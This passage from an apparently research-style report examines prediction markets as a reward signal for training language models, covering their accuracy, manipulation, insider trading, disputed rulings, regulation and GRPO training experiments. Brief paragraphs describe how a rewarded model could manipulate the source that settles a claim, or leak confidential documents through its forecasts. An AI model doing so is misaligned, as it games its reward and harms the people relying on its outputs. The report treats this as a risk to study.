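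Le leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where many plainly false or well-established claims would trade. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) includes them in an analysis of 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases at under 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, which suggests that traders overpay for unlikely outcomes, as gamblers often do. If the loss were the same at every low price, claims trading at 5 cents would come true about 4% of the time. But the loss falls to 6.3 cents per dollar if every contract has equal weight, and it becomes a gain of 4.1 cents if related contracts are first grouped by event.

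### Elections

Markets had their best-known success in the 2024 US elections. Crane and Strumpf (2026) compared daily prices with forecasts from poll-based models over roughly the last month of the campaign in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. Kalshi gave them its trading data. The table shows average Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Presidency, national | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
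|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

The first column is weak evidence because it covers a single event. Trump won, so the forecaster that had given him the highest probability got the best score. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5%, while the models stayed near 50%. If Harris had won, Polymarket would have scored about 0.35 and the models about 0.25. The battleground states add less evidence than seven separate contests would, because Trump won all of them. The Senate races are a better test because their results were mixed, and Kalshi beat FiveThirtyEight by only 0.004 in those races.

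FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for the House districts were more accurate than Kalshi's prices, and were ahead in 20 of the 24. Kalshi opened these markets six days before the election, and they drew $236,000 in total, compared with $10 million for the Senate races. Kalshi's score of 0.241 was barely better than calling every district a toss-up. Using FiveThirtyEight's forecasts to bet one contract a day against each Kalshi price would have made 58 cents per dollar staked. Crane and Strumpf think the lack of money explains the inaccurate prices, but concede that the sample is too small to rule out bad luck that week.

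Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in the same election. No model they tested beat the market on the presidential contract, but some clearly beat the markets on less visible races. This matters for a truthfulness signal because a market on an obscure claim would be more like a market on a House race than one on the presidency.

Results from 2026 are less favourable. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, lists surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, though a few upsets prove little on their own. In the US midterms in November, the markets correctly favoured the Democrats, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). But a New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets were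 no better than election forecasts for most of the race and did better only near the end, as the polls and forecasts became stale.

### Infectious disease

In January 2026 Polymarket opened weekly markets on how many Americans would be in hospital with flu over the season. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared 16 of these markets with FluSight, a US government project that collects and combines forecasts from research groups. The markets did worse than roughly four-fifths of the individual models, and worse than the combined forecast on every measure. The best mixture of the market and the combined forecast gave the market no weight under either the Brier or the logarithmic score.

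Polymarket's monthly measles markets were less accurate than an even simpler method, ARIMA, a standard statistical technique that projects past case counts forward. ARIMA did better than the market in every month from January to April 2026, and its logarithmic score was about 34% better. Traders could see the same case counts, as well as the news and the output of any model they chose to run.

Some flu prices were plainly wrong. The markets were about a running total, which can only rise, but in the first one traders put 7.84% of the probability on totals lower than the latest official figure. Anyone who had read that figure could have sold shares in those totals at an almost certain profit. The misplaced probability fell to around 1% within a few weeks but never disappeared. A typical week's market drew only $15,000 to $25,000 in trades, so traders could make little money by correcting the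 error.

Dudley and Magdaleno argue that their method favours the markets, because they averaged each market's score over the whole time it was open, including late prices that reflected newer data. But the average also includes early prices, so the method may favour the markets less than they suggest. They studied one platform for less than a full season, and the measles result covers only four months.

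Kalshi had similar trouble with COVID-19 in 2021. Its weekly markets on cases and vaccinations averaged $8,000 each, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026). One of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level. A week later, the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed that level.

The disease markets were new, but new markets can do well. In September 2025, Polymarket began listing markets on whether companies would beat analysts' earnings forecasts. Gomez-Cram reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that the markets were right 78% of the time on the day before the announcement, compared with 62% for the analysts. In their working paper, Gomez Cram, Guo and colleagues also find that the markets were less biased than the analysts, though they overreacted in the short term. Many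 people already study earnings for a living and are used to placing bets, while most epidemiologists are not used to betting.

### Play money against real money

Hypermind's market is free to join, and, as on NewsFutures, traders can build a large stake only by forecasting well. The best traders share cash prizes, which have totaled €72,000 over twelve years. Servan-Schreiber's report covers 1,141 resolved markets, 70% of them on elections and geopolitics.

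Hypermind's average Brier score was 0.119, compared with 0.165 on 259 Polymarket markets and 0.199 on 183 Kalshi markets. Part of the gap comes from sport, where both real-money sites did badly and Hypermind has few markets. Reweighting the two sites' results to match Hypermind's mix of subjects improves Polymarket's score to 0.155 and Kalshi's to 0.151.

This is a loose comparison, because the platforms share hardly any questions. The reweighting gives economic questions 21% of the weight, but only about 13 of the Kalshi markets were economic. Hypermind also scores each candidate in a crowded race as a separate claim, and candidates with little chance are easy to predict. That probably explains little of the lead, since Hypermind's score on two-outcome markets alone was about 0.125. Servan-Schreiber concludes only that the three sites are in the same range. The Asterisk article, by a former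 Metaculus employee who now runs a company that supplies AI forecasters, found too little overlap to compare real-money markets with Manifold or Metaculus.

Hypermind's traders may also have relied on information from real-money betting, since they could see the prices on Polymarket and Kalshi, just as NewsFutures players could see bookmakers' odds on football. For a claim with no prices elsewhere, they would have to do the research themselves. The report therefore supports using points for well-covered public events, but is weaker evidence about the obscure claims that a developer might want to check.

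### Who makes the prices accurate

The usual explanation for a market's accuracy is that it pools what a large crowd knows. Gomez-Cram and three colleagues at London Business School and Yale tested this on Polymarket trades from 2023 to 2025. According to the Jerusalem Post, the sample included 1.72 million accounts, 98,906 events and about $13.76 billion in trades. LeCompte explains in *Wisdom of a Few?* that the researchers compared each account's bets with bets made at random, and classed an account as skilled if luck could not explain its winnings.

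Skilled traders made up 3.1% of accounts, and market makers, who post standing offers to buy and sell, made up another 0.1%. Together they took more than 30% of the profits. Gomez-Cram writes that the skilled traders' bets predicted both later prices and final outcomes, and that they reacted to news immediately. The majority did most of the trading without making prices more accurate, and the skilled minority profited from their losses. In the 2026 midterms, more than half of Polymarket accounts also lost money, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

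With so many accounts, some will look skilled by luck. When the researchers checked the skilled accounts against data they had not used to select them, more than half no longer qualified. The 44% that still qualified were far more than the roughly 3% expected by chance.

Kalshi's election traders were also unrepresentative of the electorate. Crane and Strumpf report that 86% of them were men and half were under 30. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris, the losing candidate. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to how their neighbours voted. Apparently, a market with unrepresentative traders can still produce good prices if the people who trade most are trying to make money.

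*Whether Is Not When* (2026) examines Polymarket contracts on when something will happen and identifies 337 active accounts whose profits from timing were too large to be luck. But knowing what the skilled accounts were buying did not improve on a forecast made from the current price. The two findings are compatible, because once skilled traders have moved a price, it already reflects what they know.

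If a few traders account for most of a market's accuracy, more money from everyone else may not improve it. Decker tested this on Polymarket, where traders who win a bet tend to put the winnings into the kinds of markets they already trade. Winning an evenly priced bet is largely luck, so this money reaches those markets more or less at random. The extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run. Decker points out that the prospect of a bigger market could still attract people with better methods. The Asterisk analysis found that busier markets were more accurate only if they lasted at least 90 days, perhaps because experts take time to arrive.

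A developer setting up markets on a model's claims might therefore do better to recruit a few dozen people who know the subject than thousands who don't. Those few would still need a good reason to take part, as the House and flu markets suggest.

### Questions that run for years

Market prices are less accurate the further they are from resolution. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) reports Brier scores on Polymarket of 0.032 for prices within 30 days of settlement and 0.107 for prices more than 180 days before it. Some of the decline is unavoidable because less is known earlier, but part of it comes from the cost of locking up money. Adjusting for this cost brings long-range prices much closer to calibration.

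It is unclear how much a long horizon reduces market accuracy in practice. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a long horizon increased the average pricing error by 0.72 percentage points. The theory predicted an error of about 6 points for a two-year claim with a true probability of 5% or 95%.

There is little evidence on claims that take many years to resolve, because the large platforms are young. The Kalshi trades in Le's data begin in July 2021 and the Polymarket trades in March 2023, so no trade in that sample was made more than four and a half years before the outcome. Le's longest time category is "over a month".

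The long questions that have resolved are a skewed sample. Suppose that in 2022 a site listed 100 claims that various events would happen before 2032, and that 20 of them will come true at a steady rate of two a year. By 2026 eight claims have resolved, all to Yes. The other 92, including every false one, are still open. A forecaster who gave each claim a 20% chance was perfectly calibrated, but on the resolved claims alone, the forecaster appears to have given a 20% chance to events that always happened. Limiting a study to short questions avoids this error but doesn't measure accuracy on long ones.

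Even after the deadline, people may be unable to agree on a ruling. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. People could disagree about how accurate the forecasts had to be to count as reliable. Turning a vague expectation about the distant future into a precise question takes skill and effort, so the long-range claims that reach a market are likely to be those that are easy to state precisely, such as whether a number will pass a threshold, and these may not be the most important.

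### Which questions get a market

Platforms list what people want to bet on. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and noted a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week. The Asterisk article classified only 6,797 of about 194,000 markets on the two sites, or 3.5%, as potentially useful to anyone besides the bettors. Within this set, 85% of the volume in markets that might help readers interpret economic news was on US interest rates, which professional forecasters and financial markets already predict.

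The same thing happens within a subject. The weekly flu markets attracted little money, but a Polymarket contract on whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic drew about $14 million, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. An outbreak on a cruise ship had put the virus in the news. The contract's price started at 19% and had fallen to 5% by the time the article appeared.

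Researchers narrow the sample further. Le excludes contracts with fewer than ten trades, and the median Kalshi contract had only 47. The published record therefore contains little evidence about market accuracy on claims that almost nobody traded, and none on claims that no platform listed.

Bettors tend to prefer questions that are in doubt, will be settled soon and make a good story. Much of what people ask language models is different. For example, whether two drugs interact is already known, and the question interests few bettors. A developer could set up special markets for such claims, but could not assume that their prices would be wrong in the same way as prices in existing markets. Le's model predicted b fairly well when a single combination of subject, horizon and trade size was left out of the data used to fit it, but poorly when a whole subject was left out. A correction learned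 from politics or sport may therefore be useless for chemistry, and the developer would need a new set of resolved chemistry claims to find out how far to trust the prices.

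## Manipulation, inside information and disputed outcomes in markets in operation

A developer with enough past rulings can correct a price for consistent biases. The correction fails if someone deliberately moves the price, and it makes the price less accurate if the rulings are wrong. Deliberate price moves and wrong rulings have both occurred in large markets with many millions of dollars at stake.

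### Moving the price

During the last two weeks of the 2012 US presidential campaign, a single trader placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney at Intrade, then the best-known prediction market. Rothschild and Sethi, who studied the trades account by account, put the trader's loss over those two weeks at close to $4 million. During this buying, Romney contracts traded several cents higher on Intrade than on Betfair, a larger betting exchange. The trader may have wanted the campaign to look stronger to donors and journalists than it was, and $4 million is small compared with a presidential advertising budget. But a wealthy trader who was simply optimistic about Romney's chances would have left much the same record, and the trader has never explained the bets in public.

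Many people suspected a repeat in October 2024, when four Polymarket accounts bet about $30 million on Donald Trump and the price of a contract on his winning rose from around 50 cents to above 60. Polymarket investigated and said the accounts belonged to one French trader and it had found no manipulation. The trader, who called himself Théo, told the Wall Street Journal that he had paid for polls asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote, and that these showed more support for Trump than ordinary polls. He won about $85 million. France's gambling regulator then looked into the site, and Polymarket stopped taking bets from France.

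One win doesn't prove that Théo's polls were better than anyone else's, but he had sought information that other traders lacked, which is what a market is supposed to reward. During the buying, nobody could have told from the price that his trades had research behind them and the Romney trader's didn't. A model trained on a price reward would have earned a few extra cents for predicting a Romney win in 2012 and a Trump win in 2024. An outcome reward would have penalised the Romney prediction as soon as the votes were counted.

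An order of a given size moves the price much more in a young market than in a mature one. Nechepurenko cites an analysis of the 2024 presidential market, which found that this effect fell more than tenfold as the election approached. A market on a single claim by a language model would probably stay as thin as the presidential market was in its early months.

Wash traders distort a market's volume rather than its price. They trade with themselves, usually through several accounts, to make the market look busier than it is. Researchers at Columbia University, including Sethi, searched Polymarket for groups of wallets that traded mostly with each other and seldom held a position for long. In November 2025 they estimated that such trades made up about a quarter of the site's volume over three years, with a peak of nearly 60% in December 2024. Many users expected Polymarket to give its most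 active traders a digital token, which would explain the wash trading.

Wash trading, in which people buy from themselves, need not move the price, so it may not directly teach a model anything false. It does harm when a developer uses volume to decide which prices to trust. A developer might do this because busy markets recovered faster in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, but fake trades add volume without adding anyone who would correct an error.

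### Moving the event, or the source that settles it

A trader who can't keep a market's price wrong may still be able to manipulate the figure used to settle the market. In Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, Yes wins if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. Until August 2026, the outcome was decided by comparing two snapshots of a reference price that combined data from many exchanges. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found evidence that some traders bought one side of the contract and then traded Bitcoin itself in the last seconds to move the reference price far enough for that side to win.

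When a contract is close, a manipulator can decide it with one burst of orders at the end of the five-minute window, because the median price change over a window was only 0.066%. That takes less money than outweighing all the trading in the window. The median contract drew about 105,000 one-dollar shares, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands in the same five minutes on Binance, the largest crypto exchange.

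After the contracts launched on 12 February 2026, net orders on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The rise was almost four times as large in contracts still priced near even, where a push could matter most. About a quarter of the price move in those contracts reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by genuine news would have lasted.

Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of contracts, about 1,600, with the heaviest last-second orders compared with the rest of the window. When those orders went against the favourite, upsets were far more common than usual:

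| Price just before the close | Result | Normal contracts | Heavy late orders against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near even | Underdog won | 41% | 65% |
| Favourite at 90–100% | Favourite lost | 1% | 34% |

The table alone doesn't prove manipulation, because any large late move in Bitcoin, honest or not, will make some favourites lose. Hedging is another innocent explanation, since a firm that has sold many contracts might trade Bitcoin to limit its risk. The researchers reply that a contract at 95 cents leaves almost nothing to hedge, and that a hedger would build up a position gradually rather than in a final burst.

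The researchers identified 821 of about 243,000 wallets as likely manipulators. These wallets made $8.2 million on the 1,600 contracts in two months and broke even on the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers selected the wallets by their winnings and could not see their owners' orders on Binance, so some of the 821 may just have been lucky.

The best evidence came from a rule change. The first version of the paper appeared on 30 June 2026, Bloomberg reported it in mid-July, and on 30 July Polymarket announced that it would settle the contracts on an average price. Since 14 August the average has covered 60 seconds, so a price push in the last ten seconds counts for only a sixth as much. Heavy late orders against the favourite then no longer won more often than usual. Using the same method on the 79 days before the switch, the researchers had identified 921 wallets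 that won $7.4 million. Those wallets made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Part of that fall would have happened to any group chosen for its past winnings, but luck doesn't explain why the late orders lost their advantage.

A longer window also helps prevent manipulation. In fifteen-minute contracts settled by the same rule, last-second orders rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. Over fifteen minutes, ordinary trading usually moves Bitcoin's price too far from where it started for one push to bring it back.

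A trader who knows what Bitcoin is really worth can still lose on a contract that pays according to a price somebody has just manipulated. The informed traders whom manipulators attract, according to Hanson and Oprea, therefore offer no protection here.

The rulings in these markets were accurate, in that the reference price did finish where the ruling put it. A model trained on them would still learn more about manipulators than about Bitcoin. A forecast of 99% has an expected logarithmic score of −0.06 if favourites lose 1% of the time, but −1.57 if they lose 34% of the time. A model that couldn't tell which contracts someone would manipulate would learn to be less confident in all its forecasts. A more capable model would learn when to expect manipulation, for example at night, when 56% of the suspect contracts closed, compared with 40% of normal ones.

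Most claims settle on a published report, so the easiest way to manipulate a market may be to pressure the person who writes the report. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. More than $14 million had been bet on a Polymarket market about the dates of Iranian strikes, which didn't count intercepted missiles. According to Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026), which draws on Fabian's own account, bettors asked him to change the report, circulated a fake screenshot in which he agreed to, and finally threatened his life, saying that he was about to cost them $900,000. One bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him, but Fabian didn't give in.

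On the night of 15 November 2025, someone with inside access changed a map of the war in Ukraine to show a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket was using the map, published by the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, to settle bets on whether Russia would take the town of Myrnohrad. The institute removed the change by morning and said that no one had authorised it, but by then the market had reportedly paid out.

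A model rewarded on such outcomes learns to predict what the named source will publish, which is normally the same as predicting what happened. But if the model can also send emails, edit web pages or publish articles, it can earn the same reward by influencing the source as by being right. A developer can make this harder by requiring several independent sources to agree, much as averaging made the Bitcoin price harder to manipulate.

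### Trading on secrets

In the hours before the announcement of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, the price of a bet on María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, rose on Polymarket from under 4 cents to over 70 cents. She won, and three accounts reportedly made a total of about $90,000. The Norwegian Nobel Institute opened an investigation, and its director said that espionage was the most likely explanation.

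Purely as a forecast, the price got much better. Its Brier score fell from about 0.92 to below 0.09 before the outcome was public. Insiders know the most, and a market is meant to draw out what individuals know.

People have made far more money from military secrets. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes six new wallets that bought Yes shares for as little as 10 cents in the hours before Iran's strike on Israel in October 2024, and made about $1.2 million. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an army master sergeant, with trading on classified information about the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. It was the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, reports that Van Dyke allegedly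 turned $33,000 into more than $400,000.

An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). Polymarket's earnings markets had been more accurate than Wall Street analysts, but the case raises the possibility that some of that accuracy came from people who had already seen the figures.

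An insider's profit comes from whoever took the other side of the bet. Those traders learn to demand better prices, or to avoid claims whose outcome somebody could know in advance, and the market loses the information they would have brought. So a leak can make one price more accurate, while the expectation of leaks makes others less accurate.

The incentives for officials are more worrying. A soldier who stands to gain $400,000 if an operation happens by Friday has a reason to want it to go ahead by then, wise or not. An official might also delay an announcement until they have finished buying. A sudden jump in the price could warn the target of a raid. *ForesightFlow* (2026) points out that open access and pseudonymous accounts, which help a market gather information from anyone, also suit people selling secrets.

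It is unclear whether inside trading makes prices more accurate overall. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), an archive of 1.2 billion trades, reports larger forecast errors in markets with more "toxic" order flow, meaning one-sided buying or selling that dealers fear may come from someone better informed. This doesn't show that insiders make prices less accurate, because insiders have the most to gain where the price is already badly wrong, and one-sided trading can also come from an excited crowd.

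Insider trading is hard to identify partly because bets based on inside information can look like skilled bets. After the 2026 midterms, the New York Times raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, examined the trader's longer betting history and found that it suggested other explanations. More formal methods need data that is often missing. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) tried to measure how much information had leaked into 18 markets on the US-Iran conflict, but could complete the calculation for only one.

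For a developer who trains on public events, a leak mostly helps, because the price then reflects the outcome early. The danger is greater when the model itself has access to confidential information, such as the unreleased accounts, legal files and medical records that companies let models read. If a developer rewards such a model for beating the market, the model will learn to base its forecasts on these documents, and its stated probabilities will reveal what they contain. A model that can also influence the event has the same incentive as the soldier.

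### Disputed rulings

Traders can be honest and well informed and still lose if the ruling is wrong. Polymarket's documentation describes how most of its markets get a ruling:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone who disagrees can challenge it by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal becomes the ruling, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
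3. A challenge leads to a second proposal, which other people can challenge in turn.
4. After a second challenge, people submit evidence for 24 to 48 hours in chat channels run by UMA, a separate crypto project.
5. Holders of UMA's digital token vote for about 48 hours, and larger holders have more votes.

A UMA ruling takes about two hours if nobody objects and four to six days if it goes to a vote. The two-hour process works only if someone is watching for wrong rulings, which is fair to assume for a presidential election but not for an obscure claim. UMA pays voters who side with the majority and fines those who don't, so voters do best by guessing how everyone else will vote, as in other schemes that pay for agreement.

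Polymarket can add a note to a market's rules after trading has started, as long as the note doesn't change the basic intent of the question. Such a note decided an $85 million market on whether Strategy, a company that owns a large stock of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. The same day, Polymarket added a note saying that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify". The market went to a vote, and 98.6% of the voting power backed No.

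One trader said he had lost $500,000, and another had bought nearly 50,000 Yes shares for about 70 cents each. The question was whether the company would sell, and it did. Supporters of the ruling argued that nobody could confirm the sale before the deadline, and once Polymarket had published its note, voters had little room to disagree.

In other cases a large voter has swung the result. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack* describes how, in March 2025, a trader became one of the five largest holders of voting tokens to influence a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the US before April. The market, worth about $7 million, resolved to Yes, although the two countries did not sign a deal until the end of April. Polymarket conceded that the result went against its own guidance, but gave no refunds.

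Voting power is still concentrated. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis in which the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and at least one voter had bet on the result in about a fifth of disputes. Hart Lambur, who runs UMA, told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets are "generally treated with suspicion". *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

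Voters settled 230 disputed Polymarket contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. That is still a small share of the more than one million markets the site has hosted. Disputes are concentrated in markets with ambiguous wording. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that depended on whether an interim agreement between the US and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. Language models often make claims that are at least as vague, and nobody has written resolution rules for those claims.

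A wrong ruling corrupts outcome rewards. A model that gave Strategy's sale a 95% chance should have received a Brier score of 0.0025, but under the ruling it would have received 0.90. A wrong ruling also corrupts price rewards, because traders are forecasting the same ruling.

Random mistakes would do limited harm. If a share w of rulings came out backwards, a proper scoring rule would train the model to report

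w + p(1 − 2w)

instead of the true probability p. With w at 2%, the model would say 98% when it was certain, and a developer who knew w could undo the distortion. The mistakes in disputed markets aren't random, though. They depend on technicalities and on who holds the votes, so a model that learned to predict them would be answering a different question from the one its users ask. The obvious precaution is to drop disputed claims from the training data. The cost is that the model then gets no practice on claims that are hard to interpret, and a false ruling that nobody challenged will stay in.

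### Rules and enforcement in late 2026

US law already requires exchanges to list only contracts that are hard to manipulate. The regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), has spent 2026 writing more specific rules. In November it finalised a rule that makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities, and new reporting requirements start on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Better identity records should make it easier to see when several accounts belong to one person, as Théo's did.

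On 4 December the commission approved another rule, on how it will judge contracts involving terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) notes that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication. Contracts on war create some of the worst incentives for officials, so the rule could matter a good deal if the commission uses it to block them. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that the commission has also proposed rules to confirm its view that these markets fall under its "exclusive jurisdiction", beyond the reach of the states.

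Other agencies and the platforms are also looking for insider traders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, is monitoring prediction markets for insider trading and fraud. Contracts on company earnings in particular raise new legal questions, according to Stephanie's *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (2026). Polymarket had referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department by August. By late October it had also investigated dozens of cases related to the midterm elections, according to KZYX's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026).

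Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders, as Stephanie (2026) reports in *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*. The Bitcoin study partly supports his claim. Dai and colleagues could follow the money from wallet to wallet because Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain. Outsiders can't trace traders this way on Kalshi, which is a centralised exchange.

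The courts have not yet decided how far existing law reaches. In early December 2026 Van Dyke was due to stand trial in New York. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the one question the court had left for the trial was whether his bets were "swaps", a type of contract that the CFTC regulates.

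## Training experiments: rewarding models by outcomes or by market prices

Wrong rulings distort outcome rewards, and manipulation distorts price rewards. Even without these problems, the choice between them matters because a correctly judged outcome still depends partly on luck, while a market price depends much less on luck but can be wrong. Researchers have trained language models on both, and a few have checked whether the training changes how a model answers questions that aren't forecasts.

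### Noisy outcomes and biased prices

Suppose an event has a true probability t, the market price is m and the model's forecast is f. If the reward is the negative of the Brier score, training moves the forecast against the slope of the squared error. That slope is

- 2(f − y) if the developer scores the forecast against the outcome y, which is 1 or 0
- 2(f − m) if the developer scores it against the price.

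Suppose the true probability t is 0.60, the market price m is 0.55 and the model's forecast f is 0.50. Training on the outcome pushes the forecast up by 1 if the event happens and down by 1 if it doesn't. The average is an upward push of 0.2, the same as training on the true probability would give. Training on the market price pushes the forecast up by 0.1 every time. This is steadier, but the push reverses once the forecast passes 0.55, so the model never settles at 0.60.

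In general, the push from an outcome is right on average but has a variance of 4t(1 − t), while the push from a price has no such noise but is always off by 2(m − t). As an estimate of t, the average of N independent outcomes has an expected squared error of t(1 − t)/N, which is 0.24/N here. The price has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025. It therefore takes about 96 outcomes to estimate t as accurately as one price that is 5 points off.

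If the price is off by 1 point, it would take 2,400 outcomes, but if it is off by 10 points, it would take only 24. Le's estimates suggest that a Kalshi political contract trading at 70 cents a few days before resolution had a probability of about 83%. That is an error of 13 points, so nine outcomes would be enough to beat the price.

Each event happens only once, so a model has to learn from the outcomes of similar events. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts produce 96 outcomes in eight hours, while US presidential elections would take 384 years to produce as many. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding a model by market price when its training data contains few similar questions, and by outcome when it contains many.

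A model trained on market prices also learns any error that the prices share. If prices are 5 points too low on every question of some type, the model learns that error however many questions it sees. But if prices are too low on some questions and too high on others, for reasons unrelated to anything the model can see, the errors cancel over many questions, just as luck does. The model can then become more accurate than the prices it learned from. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained only on prices will struggle to surpass the market, but this concern applies more to shared errors than to random ones.

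### How the training algorithm can cause overconfidence

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that worked well for mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The standard version also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps training steps similar in size across questions.

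That division makes a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the model writes two answers, 75% and 85%. Both are five points off, so on average training should favour neither. The table shows how far the Brier reward for the 85% answer is above or below the group's average.

| Outcome | Chance | 85% answer, before dividing | 85% answer, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
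| Yes | 80% | +0.02 | +1 |
| No | 20% | −0.08 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | +0.6 |

The rare large penalty balances the frequent small gains until the division makes them the same size. After that, the more confident answer wins.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that the standard algorithm pushes the model towards. For a yes-or-no question with a Brier reward, and answers that lie close together, their formula reduces to

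odds of the target = t/(1 − t) × f/(1 − f).

If the true probability and the current forecast are both 80%, the target has odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Once the model reaches 94%, the target moves to 98%. Training therefore pushes the forecast towards certainty for any event that is more likely than not. On questions with three or more possible answers, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one answer to another.

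Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. After standard GRPO, 39% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without the division. The model trained with standard GRPO gave a probability of exactly zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with the French president. Ye and colleagues found that the division made probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the answer the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem.

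Leaving out the division can make training less stable. Turtel and colleagues' model began switching between English and Chinese and writing broken sentences. The researchers added penalties for gibberish, for passages in the wrong language and for answers without an explanation. They also showed the model each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes instead of how to forecast.

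### Training on outcomes

Leaked answers are the main threat to these experiments, because they let a model score well by remembering or looking up what happened. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leak. The model may have read about the outcome in its original training text, or later information may slip into the evidence it reads before forecasting.

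Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, and later on about 100,000 more that they generated automatically. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model only news headlines from before that date. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question resolved. The researchers dropped questions if OpenAI's o3 model found headlines that revealed later events. They also dropped test questions whose scheduled closing date had not yet passed, since questions that resolve early usually do so because the event happened.

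The table gives results on 1,265 test questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between stated probabilities and the share of claims that came true. A missing answer counts as a Brier score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with a related algorithm, ReMax, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
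| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Outcome rewards worked, since a small model overtook a much larger one. Squaring the untrained model's expected calibration error (ECE) gives about 0.008, so unless its errors were very uneven, better calibration accounts for less than half of the improvement. The rest would have come from getting better at separating true claims from false ones. The market still far outperformed every model.

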